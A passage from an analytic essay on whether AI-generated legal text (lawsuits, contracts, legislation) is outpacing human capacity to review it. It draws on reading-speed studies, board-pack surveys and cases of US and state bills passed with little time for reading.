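Porto Alegre is the only one of the four cases where a legislature is known to have approved a specific AI-written text without knowing that AI wrote it. The ordinance was short and dealt with a problem councillors could easily understand, so they may well have reviewed it properly. The transportation plan matters more for volume, since a federal agency can produce many pages of binding rules without a vote in Congress. But the announced speed-up is a target, and counts of rules published before and after would be needed to show that the amount of text had increased.

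### Lawsuits by people without lawyers

Courts are a better place to look, because anyone can file a case and the federal courts record every one. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation such as product-liability claims, which follow their own patterns.

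The main measure is the share of cases that are *pro se*, meaning at least one side has no lawyer. This share was close to 11% for about two decades and barely moved even during the Great Recession. In fiscal year 2025 it was 16.8%. The increase was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to write a well-organized account of what happened. It was essentially absent from patent and securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise. A chatbot helps much more with the first kind of work, so this pattern is better evidence that AI caused the increase than the overall rise is.

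The share of cases in which at least one side had no lawyer rose from 11% to 16.8%. If the number of cases with lawyers on both sides had stayed the same, that rise would mean about 63% more cases with an unrepresented side, but only about 7% more cases in total.

The text inside each case grew as well. Shah and Levy matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, the lines in a court's record that mark each motion, response, order or hearing. Full records were available for 54 of the 94 district courts, and those 54 handle about 80% of these cases. They counted entries only from a case's first 180 days and excluded cases less than 180 days old, which would have made recent activity look lower than it was. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court than before generative AI. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of cases.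 If the number of cases grew by about 63%, entries per case grew by nearly 60%, by my rough calculation from their figure.

To check whether AI was involved, Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from 2019 to 2026. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain the rise. If they sampled each year equally, the 18% figure is based on about 200 complaints and has a margin of error of around five percentage points.

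Shah and Levy call their study descriptive. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no group of courts without them to compare. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes the paper and notes that it is still a working draft. But twenty flat years followed by a jump in the types of case where a chatbot helps most is hard to explain without AI, and I would put more weight on that pattern than on anything in the House's figures.

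Another study, *The New Pro Se*, examined civil rights and other statutory cases and estimated that AI had helped write about 14% of the complaints filed since generative AI arrived, excluding those on standard forms. These complaints cited more authorities than others but didn't win more often, and courts were more likely to dismiss them, usually at an earlier stage. Judges may still be telling weak complaints from strong ones, or they may have become impatient with anything that sounds like a chatbot. The dismissal rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

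Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, argues that because AI makes legal materials so much cheaper to produce, a decline in the quality of justice may offset people's gains in access to courts. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* gives an example of how this happens. Three months after his first lawsuit failed, a man submitted a new complaint, written with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 additional filings. Court staff had to read, catalog and docket each one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling and ordered the court to shred anything further from the man.

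Schiltz did not approve what he had no time to read. A complaint asks for a ruling, and a judge who is short of time can dismiss it, so more complaints don't directly lead judges to approve more documents unread. They could do so indirectly, because federal courts can't turn cases away wholesale and only Congress can add judges. Handling 50 extra filings therefore takes time from everything else on the docket, including the proposed orders that judges are asked to sign.

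### Contracts

Most contracts are private, so there is no public record to count them from. Merger agreements are a partial exception, because public companies have to disclose them. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, found in *Why Have M&A Contracts Grown?* (2016) that they grew from about 35 single-spaced pages in 1994 to 88 in 2014. At least a fifth of the growth was new substance, such as terms covering new legal risks. As with House bills, this growth came well before AI drafting.

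The number of contracts probably depends little on the cost of drafting, since a company signs a supply agreement when it needs supplies. Cheaper drafting may make contracts longer, because a lawyer who can add ten protective clauses at no extra cost has little reason to leave them out, and the other side can respond with ten of its own. This is a guess based on incentives, and a negotiating partner can prevent the added length by sending back a bloated draft.

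### More drafts without more approvals

Even if AI multiplies drafts, Congress has limited time to debate and vote. The drafting office had received 5,623 requests by early March 2025. By March 14, the House had held 71 roll-call votes that year, and the President signed the new Congress's fourth law the next day, according to Roll Call's *Editor’s Note* (2025). Congress enacted 329 public laws in the 114th Congress and 274 in the 118th, while the number of House bills rose by 62%. Lawmakers also have to bargain for votes on anything controversial, and AI drafting doesn't remove that step.

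This objection is strong against the claim that Congress will approve many more laws, but weaker against the claim that it will approve more text, because floor time limits the number of votes much more tightly than the number of pages behind each one. The obvious way to add text is by amendment. The defense bill and the spending bills have to pass in some form every year, and members file hundreds of amendments to them, each of which a staffer with Copilot can write quickly. An AI-written amendment to the defense bill could become law within months, while a standalone bill written by AI will most likely die in committee.

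Courts and agencies don't have the same protection that limited floor time gives legislatures. A court has to dispose of every case, and an agency can issue a rule without waiting for a slot on the House calendar.

AI could also make legal text shorter. Virginia's review was meant to cut duplicate and wordy rules, and House Republicans have a tool, the Byrd Bot, that can take provisions out of a bill. It tests drafts against a Senate rule that lets senators strike non-budget provisions from certain budget bills, and suggests changes, according to Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026). Whether people use AI this way depends on whether they benefit from shorter text. A governor who has promised to cut red tape does, but a lobbyist who wants an exception for a client does not.

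Shorter text doesn't always mean less to review. If software merges three overlapping rules into one, a reviewer has to compare the new rule with all three to check that no duty or exemption has disappeared, which takes longer than reading the new rule alone.

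## How much legal text people can review

The harm from extra text depends on how fast people can check it. The argument that review will collapse depends on reviewers' capacity growing far more slowly than the text, which is mostly true. Reading speed hardly changes, and doubling the number of reviewers less than doubles the text they can check.

### Reading speed and checking speed

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. People often assume 300 when they work out how long a contract or legal case takes to read, so their estimates are probably too short. Speed reading doesn't help, because readers lose much of the meaning at more than 1,000 words a minute.

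Even 238 words per minute is a high estimate for review speed. Most of the participants were university students reading short passages, and Brysbaert excluded studies of proofreading and of studying a text for facts, which are closer to a reviewer's work. People also read more slowly when nobody is watching. In one experiment Brysbaert describes, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter in a laboratory, while those who read it at home took 69 minutes and did no better on the quiz. In another, people reading difficult passages said their minds had wandered 42% of the times they were asked.

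Legal text is harder to read than most of what these studies used. Sentences averaged 42 words in the contract language examined by the University of Texas' *Readable Contracts Part 3*. MIT researchers compared thousands of contracts with other kinds of text and found that the main source of difficulty was lawyers' habit of putting long definitions in the middle of sentences, according to MIT News. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* describes a test in which 105 US attorneys understood contract excerpts better than laypeople did, but still understood plain English versions better than legalese.

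The best indication of how much difficulty slows reading comes from an older study that Brysbaert cites, in which people read easy texts at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. The difficult text was an essay about history, so people probably read contracts even more slowly. The study also suggests a limit on how much plainer drafting could help, since going from 182 to 262 words a minute is a 44% gain. That is useful but small compared with how much AI speeds up drafting.

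Checking legal text is slower than reading it, and I don't know of a good average speed. A reasonable assumption is a fifth of ordinary reading speed, or about 48 words a minute. At that pace a reviewer has 53 seconds for a 42-word sentence. Reading it once at the speed for difficult prose takes 14 seconds, which leaves 39 to look up its defined terms, read any section it refers to and think about how the other side might use it. A specialist reviewing familiar material may need much less time, and someone working through a new tax provision may need far more.

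In June 2025, Democrats in the US Senate tried to delay President Trump's tax and spending bill by forcing a reading of all 940 pages aloud. It took some 16 hours, according to the Associated Press' *Senate Spent 16 Hours to Read Trump's 940-Page, Foot-high Bill Aloud* (2025), or about 59 pages an hour. At Brysbaert's average for reading aloud, 183 words a minute, the bill would have about 176,000 words, or 187 a page, which is plausible because Congress prints bills in large type with wide spacing. Reading it silently would have taken about 12 hours, a quarter less.

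At the clerks' pace, reading aloud a 5,600-page bill, about the length of the spending package that Congress passed in December 2020, would take about 95 hours, or almost 12 eight-hour days. If its pages hold as many words as the ones the clerks read, one person checking 48 words a minute would need about nine working weeks.

### How fast a model writes

Developers measure a model's speed in tokens per second, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second soon after its release in September 2026, and later at 71. The table compares the model's speed with people's on a 120,000-word text, about the length a long merger agreement might be with its schedules.

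| Activity | Words a minute | Time for 120,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reading, average non-fiction | 238 | 8.4 hours |
| Silent reading, difficult prose | 182 | 11 hours |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 10.9 hours |
| Close checking (assumed) | 48 | 42 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra writing, at 71 tokens a second | about 3,200 | 38 minutes |

One copy of the model therefore writes about 13 times as fast as a person reads and about 67 times as fast as a person checks the text.

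These ratios leave out some delays. GPT-6 Astra (Max) takes 214 seconds to start its answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and a long agreement may need more than one answer. Claude Opus 5 can write at most 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words, in one answer, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. But a drafter can run several copies of a model at once, each writing a different part.

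TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than the previous version. Mercury 2, the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, produced 939 tokens a second, enough to write the whole agreement in about three minutes. It wasn't among the highest-scoring models, though, and a worse draft needs more checking.

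Legal text used to take longer to draft than to check. AI has reversed this, which matters more than the exact ratio. If a lawyer writes 500 new words an hour, an invented but plausible figure, a careful checker can review them in about ten minutes. One checker could therefore keep up with five or six such lawyers, and the speed of drafting limited how much anyone had to check. Word processors and old templates had already weakened that limit, and AI removes most of what was left.

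### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a text that at least one reviewer has checked. If no two reviewers check the same passage,

coverage = reviewer hours × review rate ÷ words in the text

up to a maximum of 100%, with the review rate in words per hour. A director who spends four hours on the 120,000-word agreement covers 48% of it at ordinary reading speed (4 × 14,280 ÷ 120,000) and about 10% at the checking speed.

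Nine directors who each spend four hours checking could cover 86% of the text between them, but only if they agree who reads what. If each picks passages at random, some passages get several readers and others get none, and expected coverage falls to about 59%. If all nine start at page one, they cover about 10%. This last case is probably closest to what happens when a board gets a long document with no plan for reading it, except that most directors will read the summary instead. Reviewers could also deliberately give up full coverage and check a sample of the clauses.

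### What splitting a text loses

Nine directors could split the 42 hours of checking and cover the whole agreement in less than five hours each. But many legal mistakes are conflicts between two clauses, and a director can find those only by reading both.

If nine directors split a 900-clause agreement evenly, each reads 100 clauses. Of the 404,550 possible pairs of clauses, only 44,550, or about one in nine, go to the same director. With 18 readers, each would have half as much to read, but the share would fall to about one in 18, and conflicts between clauses would be harder to find.

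Directors could see more pairs by reading overlapping parts, but a director who reads a third of the text sees only about a ninth of the pairs. To cover every pair, nine directors would each have to read at least a third of the text, which would take about 14 hours, even with a perfect plan for who reads what.

The loss is serious in law because clauses so often depend on each other. In the bill that defined "state" as the 50 states, the definition and a section that makes grants to states each look ordinary, and only someone who has both in mind will notice the problem. Similarly, one clause of a contract may let a buyer recover its losses "except as provided in Section 9.4", and Section 9.4 may cap that recovery at a level that makes the first clause nearly worthless. Someone who reads either clause alone could reasonably approve it.

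Definitions cause the most trouble when reviewers divide up a document, because one definition can change the meaning of dozens of clauses. A board could ask every director to read all the definitions, but if they take up 15,000 of the 120,000 words, each director's share doubles from about 13,000 words to about 27,000. Moving a long definition out of the middle of a sentence should make the sentence easier to read, but it also gives reviewers another pair of passages to compare.

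A bill's word count understates how much a reviewer has to read, because much of what the reviewer needs isn't in the bill. A bill that strikes the word "or" from a paragraph of the tax code can't be understood without that paragraph, and the reviewer may also need the sections that refer to it.

Splitting an agreement among lawyers works better in practice than the one-in-nine figure suggests. Lawyers divide an agreement by subject, so the person who reads the tax clauses usually reads all of them, and most clauses are unrelated. The remaining conflicts tend to be between clauses on different subjects, such as a tax payment that triggers a default under the financing terms. To catch these, law firms have one senior lawyer read the whole agreement, which again takes roughly 42 hours, or fewer if the lawyer knows the template well.

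GPT-6 Astra accepts about 1,500 A4 pages in one request, according to Artificial Analysis, so text up to that length doesn't have to be split. The model may still miss conflicts among those pages, and somebody has to judge the ones it reports.

### When work arrives faster than people can check it

When documents arrive faster than an office can review them, the backlog keeps growing. An office that can check ten contracts a week but receives twelve will have 104 waiting after a year, more than ten weeks of work. If arrivals then drop to ten a week, the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink.

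Waiting times get much worse even before that point, because texts arrive unevenly and some take much longer to check than others. The simplest standard model of a queue has one reviewer, texts that arrive at random and checking times that vary at random. In that model the average time from a text's arrival to the end of its review is

1 ÷ (texts the reviewer can check per week − texts that arrive per week)

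in weeks. A reviewer who can check ten a week takes half a week on average to return a text if eight arrive, a week if nine arrive, two weeks at 9.5 and ten weeks at 9.9. The step from nine to 9.5 is an increase of 5.6%, almost exactly the 5.7% rise in requests to the House drafting office, and it doubles the wait. The office isn't a single reviewer and nobody has published how close to capacity it runs, so this isn't an estimate of its delays. But a small rise in requests can cause real trouble in an office that is nearly full.

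Unless it finds more capacity, an institution with a growing backlog eventually has to check each text less thoroughly, leave some text unchecked or accept fewer texts. The House does all three to some extent, through the "formatting only" track, the amendments that members add after a committee has voted and the many bills that committees ignore.

A deadline makes it hard to accept fewer texts. If a merger has to be signed on Friday, the review ends then, however much the reviewers have read and however closely.

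### What boards have time to read

The best evidence on whether reading time grows with the amount of text comes from company boards. Before each meeting, directors are supposed to read a board pack, which is a bundle of reports and proposals. Most of a pack isn't legal text, but directors have to fit reading merger agreements into the same hours.

*Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), published by the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland and the company Board Intelligence, put the average board pack at 220 pages in 2025, up 27% from 2019. The average organization also held 34% more board and committee meetings. If both increases apply to the same organizations, directors had about 70% more pages to read in a year. They still set aside around four hours of reading per meeting, although Pantelides calls that figure anecdotal.

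Board Intelligence estimates that a director can read at most 30 pages of board papers an hour. At that rate, four hours covers 120 pages, which is 55% of an average pack, or 41% of the 294-page average at companies with a turnover above £500 million. If the pages are fairly full, at about 480 words each, 30 pages an hour is 238 words a minute, which is an ordinary speed for reading but not for checking.

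Board Intelligence sells software and advice for preparing board papers, so it benefits if packs look too long. Its figure of 30 pages an hour comes from its advisory work rather than a published experiment. The 2026 report relies mainly on people who used the company's self-assessment tool and cost calculator, and organizations with bad packs may be more likely to use them. Still, 63% of respondents weren't confident that anyone had fully read and digested the pack, and only 48% said papers always arrived five working days before the meeting.

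Another study supports this, though Board Intelligence was involved in that one too. It surveyed organizations with the Society for Corporate Governance, and half had heard from directors that the materials were too long, according to Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026).

Directors can find some more time to read when board packs grow. An earlier study by Board Intelligence found that they spent just under four hours on each pack, 30% more than in 2011, but reading time seems not to have risen further.

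AI explains little of the growth so far. Board Agenda (2017) reported on a survey by the same two organizations in which packs at the largest companies already ran to more than 250 pages, and 74% of respondents said theirs were bigger than necessary. Even in 2026, only 10% of the organizations in the Society's study said they used AI to prepare or distribute board materials or to document meetings, though staff may use it without telling anyone. Pantelides blames the growth on new reporting duties, a more complicated business environment and the habit of including everything just in case.

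ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that insurers often include a regulatory report of 100 or more pages in full in directors' packs. At 30 pages an hour, one such report takes more than three of a director's four hours of reading time. AI makes it easier to add such material but could also help staff cut it, so its effect on packs depends on how staff use it.

### Hiring more reviewers

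Paying for more review is practical for a large merger. At $300 an hour, 42 hours of checking costs $12,600, which is trivial next to the price of a company, and the buyer can easily hire ten lawyers instead of one. It is much less practical for a $20,000 supply contract, where the same review would cost more than half the value of the deal, or for a legislature whose budget for lawyers is fixed a year ahead.

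Adding reviewers is slow because they take years to train. US law students spend more than 1,550 hours reading cases in their casebooks by graduation, according to *In the Eyes of the Law Student* (2017), and they still have to learn a specialty on the job.

New reviewers can reduce capacity at first, because experienced ones have to train them. In an invented example, an office of ten hires five people. In the first year, each new person does a fifth of an experienced reviewer's work and takes up three tenths of an experienced reviewer's time. The office gains 1.0 reviewers' worth of work and loses 1.5, so it checks 5% less text with 50% more staff. If each new person does three fifths of a full share in the second year and needs a tenth of a colleague's time, the office can check 25% more text than it could before hiring. The House drafting office has a milder version of this problem, since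 its headcount has grown much faster than its combined experience. Hiring works if the extra text arrives slowly and predictably, but AI can raise the volume in months.

Hiring more staff also doesn't give the approver more time. A senator can hire ten more lawyers, but they can't vote, and the Senate can't add senators to divide up a long bill. The staff have to condense their findings into something the approver has time to read. A five-page, 2,500-word memo to a director on the 120,000-word agreement is about 2% as long as the agreement. The director's vote can then depend only on what the staff included, unless the director thinks to ask about something they left out.

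## How legislatures have handled bills too long to read

Long before chatbots could draft legislation, Congress was passing bills too long for its members to read. Its record is therefore good evidence on whether institutions approve text unreviewed when there is more than they can check. Most of these were omnibus bills, which combine many separate measures into one text that members vote on as a whole.

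### December 2020

In late 2020, Congress had to fund the government for another year, and party leaders wanted to pass pandemic relief at the same time. They negotiated almost entirely behind closed doors. Over the weekend before the vote, Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, asked to read even part of the spending text and was refused. Leaders announced a deal on Sunday, December 20. According to The Hill's *Ocasio-Cortez, other lawmakers criticize lack of time to review mammoth bill* (2020), members still had no official text at about 1 p.m. on Monday, though Griffith obtained a "bootleg" copy of just over 3,000 pages that day.

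A bill that combined $900 billion of relief with all 12 annual spending bills ran to 5,593 pages. The Senate Historical Office could not find a longer bill that had passed Congress, according to Associated Press' *Too big to read*. The bill also contained hundreds of unrelated items, including an overhaul of aircraft certification, two new Smithsonian museums and an end to criminal penalties for using the Swiss coat of arms. The official text appeared at 2 p.m. Dean Phillips, a Minnesota Democrat who had worked on the relief compromise, tweeted that the vote was about six hours away. He would have had to read more than 15 pages a minute to finish in time.

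The House passed the bill that evening, and the Senate passed it shortly before midnight, 92 to 6. Congress also passed a week of temporary funding to give clerks time to prepare the official copy, which they began sending to the President on December 24, about three days later. Members had an afternoon and evening to read the bill before voting.

Some parts of the bill had already existed as separate bills, and leaders released long summaries that listed most of the items. A member who had worked on the aircraft provisions in committee probably knew what they were supposed to do. But members had no time to check that the final text matched the version they remembered, and the Associated Press thought most lawmakers were unlikely to know that the smaller items were in it.

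Griffith's bootleg copy suggests that thousands of pages existed before the official release. Leaders could have posted the finished parts over the weekend so that committee staff, lobbyists and reporters could start reading them. The bill was too long for anyone to read in six hours, and the leaders decided to give members only that much time.

### May 2025

House Republican leaders released a 42-page amendment to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act just hours before the final House vote, according to Roll Call's *Sweeping budget package passes House after weeks of arm twisting* (2025). The bill carried much of President Trump's domestic agenda, including tax cuts, border security money and cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Speaker Mike Johnson wanted the House to pass it by Memorial Day. Republicans from high-tax states wanted more tax relief, others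 wanted deeper spending cuts, and he could lose very few votes from either group. The amendment won over enough of them for the bill to pass.

The final version, 1,037 pages long, reached the floor at 10:40 p.m. on May 21. Debate opened before midnight, and the House passed the bill 215 to 214 about eight hours after the text was ready.

Within two weeks of the House passing the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in May 2025, two Republicans who had voted for it said they had not known about parts of it. The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) describes a town hall where Mike Flood of Nebraska told a booing crowd he had not known about a clause limiting judges' power to hold people in contempt for violating court orders. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said the same about a clause barring states from regulating artificial intelligence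 for ten years. She wrote that she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there".

Greene blamed the bill's length and last-minute changes, but neither clause was a last-minute change. Flood's had left committee three weeks before the House voted. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the AI clause on May 14, and two days later 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. Democrats also raised it repeatedly in the debate. Both members had at least a week in which a staffer could have found the clause with a search or a phone call. They seem to have followed a leadership that wanted the bill passed and had no reason to draw attention to its least popular parts.

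Their accounts may not be entirely true, since both had something to gain from disowning an unpopular clause. The Times' reporters called the bill's size a "politically expedient excuse" that members often use. But the bill passed by a single vote, so it would have failed if Greene had voted no and nobody else had changed sides. Leaders would probably have softened the clause or found another vote, but that night she had enough bargaining power to get it changed, and by her own account she didn't know she had a reason to use it.

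### How the AI clause came out

States had a lot at stake in the AI clause. Stanford researchers had counted 131 AI laws in 43 states since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). California alone had enacted 20 and was considering 30 more.

In the Senate, Republicans first rewrote the clause to tie it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then negotiated with Ted Cruz of Texas, its main defender, to cut the ban from ten years to five. After the talks failed, she joined three other senators on June 30 in an amendment to remove the ban, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate agreed to the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, during a 27-hour run of votes on amendments. The Senate's version of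 the bill also left out Flood's contempt clause. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that the House accepted that version on July 3 and the President signed it a day later.

The 99–1 vote overstates how unpopular the clause was, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. But the Senate did remove a clause that the House had approved. Forty days passed between the two votes, and in that time state officials and advocacy groups explained the clause to senators. Senate rules also let members force a vote on the clause alone, while House members who disliked it could only vote against the whole bill, including its tax provisions.

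Outside readers did this well partly because it was obvious who would lose from the clause. State attorneys general employ lawyers who watch for federal laws that override state law, but no similar group watches for wrong cross-references.

### A clause that members found in time

In November 2025 the House took up a Senate package to reopen the parts of the federal government that had been closed since October 1. This time, members of the second chamber found a clause that let senators sue for at least $500,000 when federal investigators searched their phone records without telling them. The clause applied to past searches, so several Republican senators whose records prosecutors had obtained while investigating the January 6 attack could sue immediately.

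Senate leaders had arranged this quietly. Most of the senators who stood to gain didn't know about it until the text came out, according to Fox News. Dan Sullivan of Alaska learned of it when he and his staff read the bill. Tom Cole, who chaired the House's spending committee and was presenting the package to the Rules Committee, said he hadn't known about it either.

House members heard about the clause a day or two before they voted. Roll Call's *Senate payouts unnerve some in House GOP ahead of shutdown vote* (2025) quotes several Republicans who thought it was wrong but would not remove it. Austin Scott of Georgia said any change would send the bill back to the Senate and restart the dispute that had shut down the government. Griffith, who had searched for a copy of the 2020 bill, called the clause "highly suspect" but refused to vote for any amendment. The House passed the package with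 the clause in it.

A week later the House voted 426–0 to repeal the provision, according to The Washington Times (2025), but the Senate didn't go along at first. In January the House voted 427–0 to attach the repeal to another set of spending bills that had to pass within days, as Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026) reported. The President signed the repeal on February 3, about twelve weeks after the provision became law.

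People who read the bill found the defect before the vote, but this didn't change the outcome because most members had already decided how to vote based on the deadline. The House was about as likely to approve the bill with this clause as without it, and another week of reading would not have changed that much while the government stayed closed.

### Errors that became law

Members noticed the payout clause because it was scandalous. Drafting errors are much harder to spot.

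The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up online marketplaces for health insurance, called exchanges. A state could run its own, and the federal government would run one in any state that didn't. One section offered tax credits to people who bought insurance through "an Exchange established by the State". Read literally, that excluded buyers in the 34 states that used the federal exchange. Opponents sued, and in July 2014 two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions on the same day. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *King v. Burwell* that the credits were available in every state. By then about 6.4 million people were relying on the disputed credits.

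Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Affordable Care Act had "more than a few examples of inartful drafting", including three different sections numbered 1563. He connected this to how Congress passed it, with key parts written behind closed doors and a procedure that limited debate. The Senate had also expected to tidy its text in negotiations with the House. Then the Democrats lost a Senate seat they needed, and the House passed the Senate's version as it stood, with a separate bill for a limited set of amendments. Some of the challengers argued that Congress had deliberately limited subsidies to state-run exchanges to push states into building them. A one-line amendment would have ended the argument, but Republicans controlled the House from 2011 and wanted to repeal the law.

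The "retail glitch" in the 2017 tax act was plainly a mistake. The lawmakers who wrote the final version meant to let businesses deduct the cost of improving the inside of a commercial building over 15 years, which would also have qualified it for an immediate full deduction under another provision. The official explanation described the 15-year period, but the statute omitted it, so the ordinary 39-year period applied. A shop that spent $390,000 on floors and lighting could deduct about $10,000 a year. At the 21% corporate tax rate, it saved roughly $2,100 in the first year instead of $81,900.

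Congress corrected this 27 months later, in a pandemic relief law passed in March 2020. The delay was partly because Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate to fix an act that every Democrat had opposed. The correction applied retroactively, so businesses had to amend old returns or change their accounting method. Another mistake in the same act, which gave farmers a large tax advantage for selling to cooperatives, lasted only three months. Private grain buyers were losing business, and Democrats agreed to a correction in exchange for more tax credits for low-income housing.

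The retail glitch suggests that relying on summaries is risky for approvers. A member who carefully read the official explanation would have believed that the act contained the 15-year period. To find the error, somebody had to compare the explanation with the statute, and the statute with the part of the tax code it amended.

### Why leaders write bills like this

Few bills become law in a divided Congress, so the ones that must pass attract other measures. Glen Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001) describes omnibus bills in Congress as a way around gridlock. Leaders attach measures that would stall alone to a bill with broad support, and members who dislike some parts accept the package for the sake of others. This isn't always bad. The two Smithsonian museums had wide support in both parties, but one senator had blocked them earlier in December 2020, and they became law through the omnibus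 bill.

The text also arrives late because of bargaining. Each faction holds out until the deadline, when its votes give it the most leverage, and the final terms can't go into the bill until the last holdouts agree to them. Posting an unfinished deal would also give opponents time to pick it apart, and a package with 218 votes on Sunday night might lose several of them by Wednesday.

James Curry's *Legislating in the Dark* (2015) argues, from interviews with House members and staff, that party leaders and committee chairs draw much of their power from knowing more about bills than anyone else. They can hold back the text, leave little time before the vote, or choose complicated language that few offices have the staff to decode. Members who can't work out for themselves what a bill does then rely on the leaders' account of it. On this view, leaders had something to gain from allowing only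 six hours in December 2020.

Ordinary members also benefit from the arrangement, because they can claim credit for the parts of a long bill their voters like and plead ignorance about the rest, which is harder to do with a 20-page bill.

The evidence mostly suggests that Congress approves text unread by choice, not because of its length. Leaders refused to release parts of the 2020 bill that could have gone out early. Greene and Flood missed clauses that had been public for at least a week, and in November 2025 members knew about the clause and approved it anyway. Halving the length of the bills would not have prevented any of these failures. Length still makes it easier to hide a clause and more believable that a member missed it.

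### What cheaper drafting would change

If leaders decide how much time members get, longer AI-drafted bills would affect review less than calculations of reading capacity imply. At the checking speed assumed earlier, 48 words a minute, one person could check under 2% of the 2020 bill in six hours, and under 1% of a bill twice as long. In both cases, the member would depend on other people's reading.

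Most extra bills would also fail to pass, as they do in Congress. New York's legislators introduced 18,964 bills in the 2025–26 session, the most in three decades, according to *Tale of the Tape* (2026), a review by NYPIRG, a nonprofit that tracks the state legislature. The two houses passed only 759 in 2026, fewer than in any year since 2019 except the pandemic year of 2020. NYPIRG does not attribute the rise in introductions to AI.

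AI could do more damage in the last hours before a vote. When negotiators strike a deal at night, somebody has to turn it into statutory language, and the drafters' speed has limited how much could change before morning. With AI, leaders might be able to produce 400 pages overnight instead of 42. Someone would still have to agree to each new provision, which limits the growth, but members could ask for more specific favors if a staffer could draft them in minutes. The drafting office's lawyers would then have the same few hours to check far more text, much of it generated by a model without knowledge of what the negotiators meant.

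Cheap software could also help outside readers. A reporter or state official with a good model could search a 1,000-page bill for clauses that override state law in less time than it takes to print the bill. That makes each hour between posting and voting more useful to them. If Curry is right about why leaders withhold text, it also gives leaders a stronger reason to post bills late.

### Waiting periods

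The US House adopted the current version of its 72-hour rule in January 2019. The earlier version counted days instead of hours, so leaders could post a bill on Monday evening and take it up on Wednesday morning. Less than two years later, the House passed the longest bill on record within hours of its release.

The House can waive the 72-hour rule so easily because doing so takes only a simple majority. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House usually starts by adopting a resolution that removes the one-day wait for a second resolution. The second resolution sets the terms of debate and waives the 72 hours, and the House can then debate and pass the bill, all on the same day. Members of the majority party rarely vote against these resolutions. The House rejected six of the 67 that the Rules Committee reported in 2023–24, according to the committee's *Survey of Activities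 of the House Committee on Rules* (2025). Members rebelled unusually often in that Congress, and the last defeat before it was in 2002.

The House can also change a bill without restarting the 72-hour clock by adopting a resolution that automatically amends it. The 42 pages of May 2025 entered the bill this way. The Republican majority has announced a policy of waiting until the third calendar day after the release of a "major amendment" of this type. Leaders either decided that the 42 pages, which contained concessions on taxes and Medicaid, were not a major amendment, or set the policy aside.

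In June 2026 the House Rules Committee voted 6–3 to clear the way for same-day action on another budget bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). The 72-hour rule is weakest for the bills that most need it, but it probably still helps with ordinary bills, since leaders have little reason to spend floor time waiving it for them.

New York's constitution requires members to have a bill in final form for three legislative days before they pass it, unless the governor sends a "message of necessity" explaining why the vote can't wait. NYPIRG counted about 100 bills a year that passed at least one house this way between 1995 and 2004, but only about ten a year from 2012 to 2021. The number has since risen, to 29 in 2026.

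Fifteen of the 29 bills were emergency measures to keep the state running while leaders argued over a budget that was 58 days late. A legislature can approve a two-week extension of spending without much study. But another nine were the main budget bills, which set the state's spending and changed its laws on health, schools, policing and housing. The exception covers few bills, but they include some of the longest and most important.

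Even a year with few messages of necessity can include a bad case. NYPIRG found only three in 2013, the fewest in its series, but Governor Andrew Cuomo used one of them for a major gun law. The state Senate passed it on the day the text appeared. The law banned the sale of magazines that held more than seven rounds, but manufacturers made hardly any that small, and lawmakers had to suspend that part a couple of months later.

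California has the strictest rule of the three. In 2016 voters approved Proposition 54, which amended the state constitution to require that a bill be online in its final form for 72 hours before lawmakers pass it. The legislature can skip the wait only if the governor has declared an emergency and says the bill can't wait, and two thirds of the house then agree. A court could strike down a law passed in breach of the rule.

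The rule has largely held, though lawmakers have adjusted to it. In 2017 the Assembly took the position that the 72 hours applied only to the final vote, so it could still send newly amended bills to the Senate. Legislators also still replace the whole text of a bill late in the session, but three days earlier than they used to. In 2022, a bill to keep the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant open took its final form on August 28 and passed in the early hours of September 1. Three days is enough for journalists and interest groups to find the main surprises, an improvement over six hours, but not enough to find something like the retail glitch.

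Whether a legislature observes a waiting period before voting on a bill seems to depend mostly on who can waive it. In the US House, the majority that wants to pass the bill can waive it. In New York, the governor can, and has usually just negotiated the budget that needs the waiver.

### Rules that break bills up

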